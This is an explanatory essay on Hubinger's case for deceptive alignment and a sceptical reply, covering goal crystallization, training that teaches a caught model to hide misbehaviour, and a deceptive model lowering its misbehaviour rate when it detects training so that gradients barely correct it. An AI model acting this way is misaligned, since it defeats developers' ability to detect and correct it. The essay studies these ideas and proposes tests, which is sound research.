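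For training with low path dependence, Hubinger compares how simple honestly aligned and deceptive models are. An honestly aligned model's goal has to specify what the trainers want, or at least where to find it, so the goal becomes more complicated as the task does. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, and work out what the trainers want by reasoning. This reasoning makes it slower, which counts in favour of honest models. But Hubinger thinks training favours simplicity over speed, because networks with barely enough parameters to fit their data tend to generalise badly.

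Once a model is deceptive, it performs equally well in training whatever its long-term goal is, so the training loss is perfectly flat along directions that change only the goal. Because the gradient along those directions is zero, training no longer changes the goal, which Hubinger describes as having "crystallized". But nothing would restore the goal after a disturbance. Regularisation, such as weight decay, could still change it, as Hubinger notes, and so could unrelated fine-tuning that happened to move the same weights.

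If developers catch such a model misbehaving and train it to stop, Hubinger expects it to become better at hiding its misbehaviour rather than more honest. He argues that replacing its whole system of goals would be a large change, while making it slightly more cautious about when to misbehave would be a small one. Measuring distances and losses could test whether the second solution is closer and easier to reach, but the talk includes no such measurements.

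### A sceptical reply

Sceptics doubt that training would produce a deceptive model, and one estimate puts the chance below 1%. They argue that language models learn what instructions and ethical norms are during pretraining, before they have any long-term goals. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the model's behaviour to concepts it already has. If that happens before the model develops long-term goals, it has no misaligned goal to protect through deception.

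They also argue that gradient descent cannot start moving a model towards deception. Suppose the benefit from deception is ha, where h measures how far ahead the model's goals reach and a measures its awareness of being in training. The slope with respect to h is a, and the slope with respect to a is h. When h and a are both zero, both slopes are also zero, so gradient descent increases neither.

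Hubinger partly answers this in his talk by arguing that awareness (a) is useful for other reasons, especially to a model that acts in the world. Once a is above zero, the slope with respect to the horizon (h) is also above zero. Sceptics respond that a slightly longer horizon would bring no benefit, because deception helps only if the goal extends beyond the end of training. The benefit would then stay at zero until h passed some threshold, and gradient descent can't take account of benefits beyond that threshold.

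Both sides rely on assumptions about the order in which abilities develop. Experiments on path dependence give mixed evidence on this. Fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, often generalise differently and have no low-loss straight line between their weights. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, usually do have such a line. Path dependence may therefore vary with the amount of pretraining. These experiments used text classifiers, so they can't show whether a model would develop long-term goals.

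The sceptical reply also leaves open how durable deception would be, since deceptive models might be very unlikely to arise but hard to correct if they did.

### Strategy or passive geometry?

Flatness determines how much a given weight change affects a behaviour, regardless of the model's goals. A deceptive model could also resist training actively, by behaving well whenever it detected that it was being trained, which would change the gradients.

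In reinforcement learning, an unwanted behaviour could resist removal if the model rarely shows it during training. Suppose a model takes a bad action with probability p and receives a reward of −1 each time. The average gradient on the action's log-odds has size p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, but if the model recognises that it is in training and lowers p to 0.001, the gradient is about 250 times smaller. Training then gives almost no correction to the model's tendency to misbehave elsewhere, even if the behaviour loss is extremely sharp.

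This is the same calculation as for a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the fine-tuning data, so the failure of training to correct a behaviour is not in itself evidence that the model is acting strategically. Conditional misalignment follows a similar pattern and can also arise without any plan to mislead the developers.

Researchers could test whether a model is behaving well strategically by giving it evidence about whether anyone is watching, in a form that never appeared in its training. A strategic model that understood the evidence should change its behaviour, whereas a model with a backdoor tied to a fixed phrase should not.

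To test the role of geometry, the researchers could train directly on situations in which the model misbehaves, so that the gradients are no longer negligible. If two models misbehaved equally strongly at first and received the same corrective data, a difference in how quickly the models changed could reflect curvature. The researchers would still have to measure that curvature along the path of the corrective training and check whether the misbehaviour had moved to situations that the training left out.
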